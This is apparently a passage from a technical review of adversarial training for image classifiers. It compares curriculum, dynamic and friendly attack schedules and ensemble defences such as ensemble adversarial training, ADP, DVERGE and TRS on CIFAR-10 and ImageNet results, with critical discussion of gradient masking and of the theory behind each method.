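If all the lessons lasted equally long, the CIFAR-10 schedule would average 3.5 attack steps per image. The weight update adds one more pass, for a total of 4.5, compared with 8 when training uses PGD-7 from the start. The validation attacks and the discarded epochs at the end of each lesson reduce the saving. Cai and colleagues say that the basic curriculum shortens training significantly but give no figure.

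The basic schedule has a serious flaw, which Cai and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. On SVHN, a 50-layer network (ResNet-50) reached almost 100% accuracy under six-step and seven-step attacks by the end of lesson 7, but its accuracy under the six-step attack fell below 10% during lesson 9. A six-step attack should be slightly weaker than a nine-step one, so a network robust to nine-step attacks should also withstand six-step attacks. This network had apparently learned to defeat only particular attacks.

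Their remedy is batch mixing, which fills each batch with equal shares of examples from every attack strength up to the current one. On the same network, it raised the share of images that withstood all attacks of up to ten steps from 10.72% to 79.02%. But networks trained this way still failed against attacks with more steps than any in training. To counter these attacks, the group had the model round each colour value to 4 bits, or 16 possible levels, before making a prediction.

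The full method reached 69.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DenseNet-161, compared with 46.18% for standard adversarial training. The test was broad for its time, counting an image as robust only if the model withstood PGD with 1 to 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, Carlini and Wagner's iterative optimisation attack, and black-box attacks. Clean accuracy was 90.36%, about 5 points below that of an ordinarily trained network.

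### Why the gain depends on rounding

The group also tested the components separately. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, under the same combined test:

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Mixed attack strengths, no curriculum | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Curriculum with batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

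Without rounding, the curriculum did worse than standard training, and adding batch mixing made it far worse. The network trained with both the curriculum and batch mixing withstood all attacks of up to seven steps on 73.36% of images, but withstood the full set of attacks on only 2.85%. Nearly every image could therefore be altered within the limit to cause an error, and longer attacks found these alterations.

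Cai and colleagues attribute the effect of rounding to the smaller number of possible alterations. One 4-bit level covers about 16 of the original 256 values, so a change of up to 8 either leaves a value at its level or moves it to a neighbouring one. A strong attack will then often produce the same rounded image as a weak one, which the network has learned to handle. This is plausible, but the attacker can still choose between two levels for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which gives about 2³⁰⁷² possible rounded versions.

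Gradient masking is another possible explanation. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives an attack no direction. An attacker can compute gradients as if the rounding were absent, but the rounding may then undo the small changes the attack depends on. In both cases, the attack can fail even though other changes to the image would succeed. A better attack would look for changes that survive rounding, for example by rounding the image in the forward pass and ignoring the rounding in the backward pass. Cai and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2018 that easily broke rounding when it was the only defence.

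If rounding had blocked gradients completely, it should have made every model look robust, but the table shows that it added less than one point to standard training. More likely, the attacks against the curriculum-trained networks relied on finely adjusted changes that rounding destroyed.

The experiments do not settle the matter, because the group describe no attack adapted to the rounding. Their black-box attacks need no gradients from the target, so they provide a partial check, but transferred examples are weaker than direct ones. Mądry's network kept 64.2% accuracy against examples from a separately trained copy, so the 65.93% in the table is close to what transferred attacks alone might leave. Another group later reran the curriculum without mentioning rounding and found almost no gain over standard training under PGD-20.

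### Measuring how far an attack has converged

That rerun appears in Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They object to counting steps because the same number can bring the attack on one image close to a maximum of the loss and leave another far from it. Extra steps can even overshoot. They propose to measure convergence directly with the first-order stationary condition:

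$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x-x^k,\nabla_x f(\theta,x^k)\rangle$$

Here x⁰ is the original image, xᵏ the altered image after k steps, and f the loss. The expression asks how much more the loss could rise within the limit if it kept its current slope. The maximum has a closed form:

$$c(x^k)=\varepsilon\|\nabla_x f(\theta,x^k)\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\nabla_x f(\theta,x^k)\rangle$$

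The first term is the most any alteration could gain at this slope, and the second is what the current alteration has gained. A value of zero means that, to a first approximation, no permitted move would raise the loss.

For an input with two values, a limit of 1 on the change to each, and a gradient of (0.6, −0.2), the sizes of the gradient's components add up to 0.8. If the attack has moved the input by (1, 0), it has gained 0.6, so c = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The first value is already at its limit, but lowering the second by 1 would gain another 0.2 and bring c to 0.

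Wang and colleagues tested the measure on an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the test images with PGD-10 and sorted the resulting examples into 20 groups by c. Accuracy fell and loss rose steadily as c decreased. When they varied the step size used in training, the most robust networks were those whose training examples had values of c concentrated near zero, while the distribution of the loss was almost the same for every step size.

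However, the measure is zero wherever the gradient is zero, even where the loss is low, so a network with masked gradients would seem to be training on fully converged attacks. Small gradients may also partly explain the group's observation that attacks seem to converge more easily early in training than later.

Their main evidence for a curriculum comes from an experiment in which they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was significantly more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. They concluded that well-converged attacks matter late in training but are unnecessary early on, and may do harm then.

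Dynamic training turns this finding into a schedule. At epoch t, the algorithm aims for a threshold

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, the group set the starting value c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100. The threshold therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.25 at epoch 50 and to zero at epoch 100, where it stays for the last 20 epochs. After each PGD step, the algorithm stops attacking any image whose c is at or below the threshold and continues with the others, for up to ten steps. The published pseudocode reverses the inequality in the stopping indicator, but the comment beside it and the main text give the rule above. In the two-value example, the attack would stop at (1, 0) in epoch 50, because 0.2 is below 0.25, but would continue in epoch 80, when the threshold is 0.1. The check adds little computation because it uses the gradient the next step would need anyway.

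### What the convergence theorem covers

Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem, in a version corrected after a reader found an error in the first proof. It makes three assumptions:

- The gradients of the loss change at a limited rate as the parameters or the input change.
- Within the perturbation limit, the loss is strongly concave in the input, with a curvature of at least μ.
- The variance of the gradient estimates from random batches is at most σ².

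Let L_S be the average worst-case loss on the training set, and suppose that every attack reaches a value of c no greater than δ. With a suitable step size and enough updates T,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\|_2^2\le 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\delta}{\mu}$$

Δ is the difference between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. L measures how quickly the gradient of the worst-case loss can change, and L_θx measures how quickly the parameter gradient changes with the input. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The second term is proportional to δ and does not shrink with training, so imprecise attacks limit how close training can get to a point with zero gradient.

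This bound is lowest when δ is zero from the start, which means using no curriculum. The theorem limits the harm weak early attacks can do but gives no reason to expect them to help, so the only support for the schedule comes from the experiments.

The concavity assumption is also doubtful, because Mądry's group found many separate maxima for each image. Wang and colleagues justify it by the link to distributionally robust optimisation, but in WRM the concavity comes from a penalty on movement, which dynamic training lacks. They support the smoothness assumption by citing results that very large ReLU networks are nearly smooth.

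### Results on a small network

The best-controlled comparison is on the eight-layer network, because Wang and colleagues trained all the versions themselves with the same optimiser and number of epochs. Standard training gave 66.31% accuracy on clean images and 40.02% under the PGD-20 attack. Their rerun of curriculum training gave 72.40% and 40.12%, and dynamic training gave 72.17% and 42.40%. Both schedules raised clean accuracy by about 6 points, but dynamic training improved robustness by 2.4 points and curriculum training by only 0.1.

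The group also tested against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that takes 30 PGD steps on the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true one. Under this attack, dynamic training led standard training by 0.9 points, and curriculum training was 0.6 points behind.

The differences in black-box accuracy mostly reflect clean accuracy, although Wang and colleagues take them as evidence that weak early attacks improve robustness. Under PGD-20 examples transferred from a ResNet-50, accuracy was 65.60% for standard, 71.13% for curriculum and 72.02% for dynamic training. Each figure is within 1.3 points of the same network's clean accuracy, so the transferred attacks barely affected any of the networks.

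When the group trained and tested networks at the same perturbation limit, the gains from both schedules tended to shrink as the limit fell to 2/255. They suggest that the inner problem is easier to solve at small limits, which leaves less for a curriculum to improve.

### Stopping soon after the first error

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* that PGD can harm training by continuing to perturb an image after the model misclassifies it. The extra steps push the image deeper into the region of another class. Training must then fit images of one class that lie among those of another, which can distort the boundary between clean images. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. Attacks of 20 steps mixed the two classes severely, while attacks that stopped at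 the first error caused little mixing.

Their method, friendly adversarial training, checks the model's answer before each attack step:

1. If the answer is correct, PGD takes another step, up to a maximum of K.
2. If the answer is wrong and the attack has extra steps left, it uses one of them.
3. If the answer is wrong and no extra steps are left, the attack stops, and the model trains on the current image.

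The developer sets the number of extra steps, τ. For example, with K = 10 and τ = 1, an attack that first succeeds after three steps ends after four. With τ = K, the method is the same as standard adversarial training.

With τ = 0, the attack leaves an image unchanged if the model already misclassifies it. An untrained network gets about 90% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, so the first updates resemble ordinary training. As the network improves, the attacks need more steps to cause an error. The curriculum therefore follows the model's progress without a validation score or a threshold schedule, although the group still raised τ by hand in their main experiments.

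The formal objective selects the lowest-loss alteration among those that the model misclassifies by at least a small margin. If no alteration causes an error, it selects the one with the highest loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error rate under attack is at most the average loss on clean images plus the average loss on images altered in this way. The bound holds because the loss on a misclassified image is always at least 1, even for the mildest successful alteration. The bound is tighter than the corresponding one for TRADES, which uses the largest loss. Robey's group later made the related argument that the attacker should look for errors instead of maximising cross-entropy. In practice, PGD may miss an error, and the bound does not cover that case.

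Friendly training stops the attack early, so it takes fewer attack passes per image than standard training on PGD-10 examples, which always takes ten. A smaller τ saves more passes. Zhang and colleagues plot the average number for each epoch but give no overall figure. The average rises during training and jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when they reduce the learning rate and the network becomes harder to fool. If the average over a whole run were five, each image would need 6 passes instead of 11, including the training pass. This would save time only if the software dropped finished images from the batch, since otherwise the slowest image determines how long the batch takes.

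The group tried values of τ from 0 to 10 on a small network and on ResNet-18. Clean accuracy fell as τ grew, while robust accuracy levelled off at about τ = 2. The later steps of a standard attack therefore seem to lower clean accuracy without adding robustness, at least under the attacks they used.

Friendly training also tolerates larger perturbation limits. On ResNet-18, standard adversarial training's robust accuracy at 8/255 dropped sharply once the training limit exceeded about 0.06 (15/255). Friendly training avoided this drop, although with τ = 3 its accuracy also declined above 0.09. Both methods did poorly under the Carlini–Wagner attack above about 0.075. Accuracy under PGD could rise with the training limit while accuracy under Carlini–Wagner fell, which the researchers attribute to the two attacks searching in different directions. Some of the gain from larger limits is therefore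 specific to the attack used in training.

### The three schedules on the same network

Both later groups report results for WRN-32-10, a 32-layer network ten times as wide as a standard ResNet. All the figures are for CIFAR-10, with a test limit of about 8/255:

| Method | Training limit | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum | 8/255 | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
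| Dynamic | 8/255 | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

Zhang and colleagues produced only the two friendly rows and copied the others from Wang and colleagues. The clean and PGD-20 figures in the standard row are identical to those Mądry's group published in 2017, so that row probably came from them originally. The curriculum row comes from the rerun in the 2019 paper, not from the original authors. The table therefore compares networks from different groups and training runs, and some of the differences may come from details such as learning rate or training length.

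On the wide network, curriculum training has no meaningful advantage. It gains 0.26 points under PGD-20 but loses 4.5 points under Carlini–Wagner and almost 10 points of clean accuracy. On the eight-layer network, it had gained 6 points of clean accuracy. This reversal could be due to network size or to the wide baseline's different training run.

Dynamic training improves accuracy by 2.9 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.47 under Carlini–Wagner, and it loses 2.3 points of clean accuracy. At the same training limit as the baseline, friendly training gains 2 points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Its 0.33-point lead under PGD-20 could easily be chance, since the result is the median of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.4.

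Friendly training with a perturbation limit of 16/255 has the best robustness in the table. It scores 4.1 points above the baseline under PGD-20 and 1.9 points above it under Carlini–Wagner, with similar clean accuracy. Part of this gain may come from the larger limit, since the table has no standard network trained at 16/255 for comparison. The ResNet-18 experiments suggest that standard training would work poorly at that limit. If so, the schedule's main benefit would be that it allows a larger limit.

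Changing the training loss had a bigger effect than changing the schedule. Zhang and colleagues also tested WRN-34-10, a slightly deeper network, with the TRADES loss. The published TRADES model had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20. The friendly version reached 86.60% and 55.98% with a perturbation limit of 8/255 in training, or 84.39% and 57.12% with 16/255. Developers could use the limit to trade a little clean accuracy for robustness or the reverse, but the schedule changed accuracy under PGD-20 by less than one point.

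Figures copied from other papers can also be misleading. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) repeats the results for all three schedules in a comparison table, which lists friendly training at 49.86% under PGD-20 but 53.51% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stronger test, so the two figures probably come from different models.

### Per-example limits and learned schedules

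Friendly training varies the number of attack steps from image to image but keeps the same perturbation limit for all. Customized adversarial training, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives each training image its own limit. This is attractive because images lie at different distances from the decision boundary, so a limit that suits one may be too large for another.

Such methods need to be tested against strong attacks. Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues (2025), in *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?*, report that a customized model had 94.04% clean accuracy and 68.47% under PGD-20, but only 21.68% under AutoAttack. They attribute the drop to training with a single attack. The 47-point gap is also consistent with gradient masking, since PGD-20 evidently missed adversarial examples that existed for almost half of the images.

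Another approach is to learn the schedule. In LAS-AT, a 2022 method that Khamaiseh and colleagues describe, a second model generates the attack strategy for each stage of training. This could replace hand-set thresholds, but the developer has to train the second model too.

Khamaiseh and colleagues instead vary the type of attack as well as its strength. Their framework rotates several attacks across the image classes, gradually introduces stronger ones, and at key points assigns the strongest to the classes on which the model is least robust. They cite a 2021 finding that the variance in accuracy between classes is 28 times as large after adversarial training as after ordinary training. They report better robustness than competing methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Using several attacks responds to the weakness found in the early curriculum experiments,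 where networks learned to resist little besides the training attack.

A curriculum can also make the task harder in ways unrelated to attack strength. Sarkar and colleagues train without multi-step attacks. They train a network so that the pixels that most affect its output match those of a pre-trained teacher network, then gradually narrow the permitted set from all pixels to the most important 50%. On CIFAR-10, they report 90.63% clean accuracy and 59.59% accuracy under PGD-20.

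In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) order the labels instead. Their network first learns broad biological groups and then finer ones, ending with 1,010 classes of living things. They combined this curriculum with free adversarial training, a method from Shafahi's group that takes less compute. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy under a 50-step attack rose from 4.31% to 6.07%, and clean accuracy rose from 19.65% to 23.29%. The relative gain under attack is large, but the model still fails on about 94% of attacked images in this difficult dataset.

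### Starting with ordinary training

A much simpler curriculum starts with ordinary training, then switches to adversarial training at full strength. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ignition Phase*, with 20 epochs of ordinary training followed by 80 of adversarial training. They argue that a network that has already learned useful features can adapt them to withstand attacks faster than an untrained network can learn features and robustness together. In their experiments, robustness rose steeply within about five epochs of the switch.

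On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose to 72.97%, from 70.16% with 100 epochs of adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 40.88% to 41.46%, and the AutoAttack result was unchanged. Total training time fell by about 17%, close to the 18% reduction calculated from the number of passes. With ten-step attacks, 80 epochs at 11 passes and 20 at 1 pass total 900 passes, against 1,100 for adversarial training throughout.

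Robust accuracy depended on the length of the first stage, ordinary training. It was 40.13% with no ordinary training and stayed within 0.3 points of that when ordinary training took up 10% to 30% of the epochs, but it fell to 36.8% at 50% and 35.06% at 60%. Clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) also fell at those two settings, to 64.02% and 62.1%. In this set-up, a developer can therefore skip the attacks for up to about 30% of training, but not much more.

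Some baselines were weak, which makes the larger gains hard to interpret. The group's TRADES model had only 23.65% accuracy under PGD-20, less than half that of the published wide network. Adding the ordinary stage raised it to 28.45%, but this may show only that the stage helps a poorly tuned model.

The theoretical argument in *Ignition Phase* is also unconvincing. It builds on a bound from Shi and Liu (2024) that limits the final model's loss under attack by three terms: the average training loss over all rounds, the average Wasserstein distance between the data of successive rounds, and a sampling error. The derivation assumes that the loss in the last round is no higher than the average over all rounds. In a curriculum, the last rounds are the hardest, so their loss can easily be above the average. If the loss is 0.2 in a first round of ordinary training and 0.6 in a second round of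 adversarial training, the final loss is 0.6 but the average is 0.4.

The same group compared gradual curriculum training with standard PGD training under a common evaluation protocol. The curriculum often improved clean accuracy, but they found no consistent gain in robustness.

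## Developers' experiments with ensembles

Ensemble adversarial training trains a single model partly on adversarial examples made with other networks, whereas a curriculum changes the strength of the training attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed the ensemble method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) to fix single-step training, because attempts to train on multi-step attacks at ImageNet scale had failed.

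### How single-step training weakens its own attack

In single-step training, the network's parameters determine both the loss on the adversarial examples and the quality of those examples. The training loss can therefore fall in two ways, which the objective does not distinguish. The network may become robust, so that no permitted alteration raises the loss much. Alternatively, the loss may become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient points in a poor direction and the attack produces harmless examples.

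Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in Inception v3, the ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had adversarially trained in 2016. The training attack, Step-LL, takes one step towards the class with the lowest score. It reached 19% of a multi-step attack's loss on an ordinarily trained Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained network had larger gradients (0.17 on average, against 0.10), so a flat loss surface cannot explain the drop.

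With perturbations limited to 16/256, this network kept 73.4% accuracy under white-box Step-LL, but 63.7% when the examples came from an undefended network, Inception v4. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker does, so a white-box attack that lowers accuracy less than a transferred one is a sign of gradient masking.

The group exposed the problem more clearly with a small change to the attack. They used half of the perturbation limit for a random step, to move the image away from the sharply curved region, and the other half for a gradient step. This reduced accuracy to 35.2%, compared with 41.7% for an attack with two gradient steps, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original image.

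### Training on examples from fixed models

Ensemble adversarial training makes some of its adversarial examples on networks other than the one being trained. The developer first collects a few networks that others have already trained and keeps them fixed. For each batch, the algorithm randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed networks and uses it to make Step-LL examples, which replace half of the images. Adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks, so those made on a fixed network approximate the worst case reasonably well. Training cannot weaken them, because the fixed network does not change.

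The group trained Inception v3 with two or three fixed models and a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, with two. For the black-box test, they made examples on three networks absent from training and on an ensemble of those three, using five attacks each. The table converts their error rates to accuracy and gives the lowest figure under any of the 20 transferred attacks:

| Network and training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
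|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, two fixed models | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed models | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed models | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

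Using two fixed models improved each network's accuracy against transferred attacks by about 7 points and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points. There was no such gain against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters. Even on Step-LL, a weak test, the new networks did slightly worse than those from single-step training. Under the randomised step and under multi-step attacks, Tramèr and colleagues report error rates similar to those of the earlier network, whose accuracy had already fallen to 41.7% under two gradient steps.

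Adding a third fixed model improved accuracy against transferred attacks by only 0.6 points. It lowered accuracy under white-box Step-LL by 13.3 points, because the network then trained on its own adversarial examples less often. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network, and little from the variety of models. Their gradient measurements are consistent with this. Step-LL's loss rose from 7% of the multi-step attack's loss to 13% with two fixed models and 18% with three.

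They also use results on training with data from several sources to prove a bound on a network's error against a new black-box attacker. The bound assumes that the network resists the attackers used in training and that the new attacker is not much stronger on average, so it does not cover the attackers a developer would worry about most.

The Inception ResNet v2 network faced outside attacks in a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference. It came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over the other competitors' black-box attacks. The organisers had chosen easy images, on which its clean accuracy was 97.9%. Its developers then released the parameters, and many later entries built on the network. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The best worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly perturbed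 each image before passing it to the released network.

Fixed models can also save computation, because a developer can compute their gradients once and store them. With two fixed models, only a third of the batches would then need an attack pass. Tramèr and colleagues did not store the gradients, and they had to use smaller batches to fit all the models in memory. Training also converged more slowly, taking 280 epochs compared with 187 for the network of Kurakin's group.

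### When averaging several models helps

An ensemble defence keeps all its members and usually averages their outputs. Whether this weakens an attacker depends on how the members' gradients combine. Two linear models with two input values are enough to show this.

Suppose the attacker may change each input value by up to ε. In the linear account of Goodfellow's group, the attacker can shift a model's score by at most ε times the sum of the sizes of its weights. If two ensemble members have weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), the attacker can shift either score by 2ε. Their average has weights (1, 1), so the attacker can shift its score by 2ε as well. Averaging doesn't reduce the largest shift, even though the members depend on entirely different inputs, because a per-pixel limit lets the attacker change both values by the full ε.

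If two members have weights (2, 1) and (2, −1), an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can shift either member's score by up to 3ε. The second weights cancel in the average, leaving (2, 0), so the attacker can shift the average score by only 2ε. Under a per-pixel limit, an ensemble therefore gains only when its members' gradients at least partly cancel, not whenever they differ.

The angle between the gradients is a poor guide to this. Its cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first pair has a cosine of 0 and does not reduce the attacker's effect, while the second has a cosine of 0.6 and reduces it by a third. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker's effect depends instead on the length of the weight vector, and right angles do help. Averaging the first pair reduces the length from 2 to 1.41.

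The first pair also shows that a low transfer rate can be misleading. The best attack on the first member changes only the first value and has no effect on the second member. But an attacker who targets the average can change both values without losing any power.

### Disagreement about the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, look for diversity in the members' predictions. Members should agree on the right class, so the method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), makes them disagree about the wrong ones. For K members it minimises

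$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k-\alpha H(\bar F)-\beta\log\det(M^{\top}M)$$

L_k is the cross-entropy loss of member k, and H is the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Each column of M holds one member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescaled to length 1. For two members, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their columns. It is 0 if the columns are identical and 1 if no wrong class gets probability from both members.

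With three members and the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the ideal solution gives each member three wrong classes of its own. For a picture of a dog, each member might assign a probability of 0.7 to "dog" and 0.1 to each of its three wrong classes. The average is 0.7 for "dog" and 0.033 for every other class. Pang and colleagues expect an alteration that pushes one member towards "cat" to affect the others less.

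ADP's developers tested an ensemble of three ResNet-20s, small 20-layer networks, without adversarial training. ADP raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, with perturbations limited to 0.02 (about 5/255), from 6.6% to 30.4%. Most of the gain came from the entropy term, which alone raised accuracy to 26.8%. That term lowers the ensemble's confidence, much as label smoothing does by training towards probabilities below 1. Adding ADP to PGD adversarial training raised accuracy under the same attack from 32.8% to 36.2%.

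The larger gain disappeared under a longer attack. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) retrained ADP ensembles as a baseline for their method and attacked them with 50 PGD steps from five random starting points. At the same limit, the three-member ensemble had 0.4% accuracy. The eight-member ensemble had 4.9% accuracy under the white-box attack but 0.4% under transferred attacks, which Yang and colleagues read as a possible sign of gradient masking. They also cite attacks designed for ADP that exposed the same weakness.

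### Training members on each other's weaknesses

DVERGE aims at transfer directly. Take a picture of a ship and a picture of a cat. For one member of the ensemble, the algorithm alters the ship within a limit until the signals at some layer inside that member match those the cat produces. The result still looks like a ship, but the member classifies it as a cat. The other members then train on it with the label "ship":

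$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ne i}L_{f_i}\big(x'_j,\,y_s\big)$$

Here x′_j is the ship altered against member j, and y_s is its correct label. Each member in turn trains on examples that fool the others. The models that generate the attacks change throughout training, unlike those in ensemble adversarial training, and all of them remain in the final defence. No member trains on attacks against itself, so each can keep using patterns that are useful but fragile, as long as the others depend on different ones.

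DVERGE sharply reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between members. In an ensemble of three ResNet-20s, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member fooled another, at a perturbation limit of 0.03 (about 8/255). With ADP, the rate was 60–70%. GAL, a 2019 method that reduces the cosine similarity between members' gradients, left two of its three members with rates above 80%. Larger DVERGE ensembles were less consistent. With five members and a larger perturbation limit in training, 79% of the examples made against one member still fooled one of the others.

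The next table gives the accuracy of eight-model ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 0.03. The transferred attacks come from ordinarily trained ensembles. Yang and colleagues made 30 altered versions of each image and counted the defence as successful on that image only if it classified all 30 correctly.

| Training | Clean | Transferred attacks | White-box PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
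| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 10.7% |
| PGD adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 40.8% |

DVERGE does well against transferred attacks and has much better clean accuracy than adversarial training. But its robustness depends on which substitute model the attacker uses, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.0% when the transferred examples came from other DVERGE ensembles.

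Low transfer between members gave little protection against a white-box attacker. An ensemble of three members that shared only 3–6% of their adversarial examples had 2.2% accuracy under white-box attack. As with the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), an attack on one member leaves the others unaffected, but an attack on their average can fool all of them at once. Adding adversarial training to this method raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points and accuracy against transferred attacks by 1.9 points compared with adversarial training alone, but lowered accuracy against white-box attacks by 8.1 points.

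### Gradient angles and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) explains in theory why gradients at right angles are not enough. Two decision boundaries can run close together almost everywhere while zigzagging in different directions, so that the gradients are at right angles but the same alteration crosses both. Smoothness rules this out, because the gradient of a smooth model changes slowly as the input moves. For a targeted attack with an ℓ2 limit ε, under certain conditions, the probability of transfer between models F and G is at most

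$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the models' average losses on clean data. In the denominator, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's target class, B is an upper bound on the size of the gradients, S is the highest cosine between them, and β is an upper bound on how fast they change. The square root comes from the attacker's best compromise, the direction halfway between the two gradients. When the gradients are at right angles, the square root is 0.71, so the attacker can still get 71% of the full effect on each model at once.

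An example with invented numbers illustrates how much each term matters. Suppose the numerator is 0.2, ℓ_min is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.2. The bound is 11.1% when the gradients are parallel, and making them perpendicular lowers it only to 9.6%. If the models are less smooth and βε² is 1.2, the bound with perpendicular gradients rises to 18.3%.

The training method, also called TRS, adds two penalties for each pair of members: the absolute cosine between their gradients, and the size of the gradients at the worst point near the image, which a PGD search finds. It uses the absolute value because minimising the plain cosine would push the gradients towards opposite directions and make the members contradict each other. Complete opposition would indeed be a problem, since exactly opposite weights cancel to a model that ignores its input. But the cosine penalty also discourages the partial cancellation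 in (2, 1) and (2, −1), and favours (2, 0) and (0, 2), which gain nothing under a per-pixel limit.

The experiments separate the effects of the two penalties on CIFAR-10. With the cosine penalty alone, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM with a limit of 0.02 but 0.0% under 50-step PGD with a limit of 0.01, a clear case of gradient masking. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradients at the original image raised accuracy under PGD to 15.7%. Applying that penalty at the worst nearby point instead, as the full method does, raised accuracy to 50.5%. In the same test, the DVERGE ensemble had 37.1% and ADP had 9.0%.

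Smoothing, then, accounts for nearly all the robustness. Like adversarial training, TRS searches for a worst point, but it maximises the size of the gradient instead of the loss. TRS is much less robust than adversarial training. At a limit of 0.02, it had 15.1% accuracy under PGD-50, while the three-member adversarially trained ensemble in the tests by Yang's group had 59.2% under a similar attack.

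### Training members jointly or separately

Adversarial training provides most of the white-box robustness, and a developer with several networks can apply it in two ways. One is to train each network against attacks on itself and average their outputs. The other is to treat the ensemble as a single model, attack its average output and update all the networks on the same examples.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, compared the two on CIFAR-10 using 28-layer networks ten times the standard width. They trained on a mixture of clean images and images altered by seven-step attacks. They also trained a single network 15 times the standard width, which has roughly as many parameters as two of the others. The table gives clean accuracy, where reported, and accuracy after 500 attack steps with perturbations limited to 8/255. PGD here uses Adam, an adaptive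 update rule, and the signed-gradient attack is the kind used in training.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 500 steps | Signed gradient, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 44% | 46% |
| One wider network | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks trained separately | – | 47% | 49% |
| Two networks trained jointly | 87% | 52% | 55% |

Under PGD, joint training gained 8 points over one network, while separate training gained 3, no more than the wider network did. Two networks ensembled without adversarial training reached only 2% accuracy. Every model's accuracy is slightly inflated because the group chose the best checkpoint from each training run by its accuracy on the test images, but this should affect the comparison between models much less.

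The linear example suggests why joint training helps. An attack on the ensemble's average cannot exploit weights that cancel, so the joint objective rates members with weights (2, 1) and (2, −1) no worse than two members with weights (2, 0). Separate training penalises the second weight in each member, even though the other member would cancel it.

The four members of a jointly trained ensemble were poor models individually. Their accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 79.1% on clean images and from 23.7% to 43.9% under attack, while the ensemble had 87.6% and 49.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that members are more confident on images where they are robust, and so have more weight in the ensemble's average on those images, but they did not test this.

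The developers checked for one kind of gradient masking. Each member turns its scores into probabilities before averaging, and the gradient of that step can vanish when a member is very confident. Averaging the raw scores instead removes the problem, and doing so lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by only one point, to 48.7%.

Adding more members may not increase the gain much. Under a 20-step attack, ensembles of two and four both had 52% accuracy. Yang and colleagues, who also attacked the whole ensemble during adversarial training, measured 48.2% accuracy with three ResNet-20s and 48.9% with eight. Their experiment has no single network for comparison, so it does not show how much the first few members contributed.

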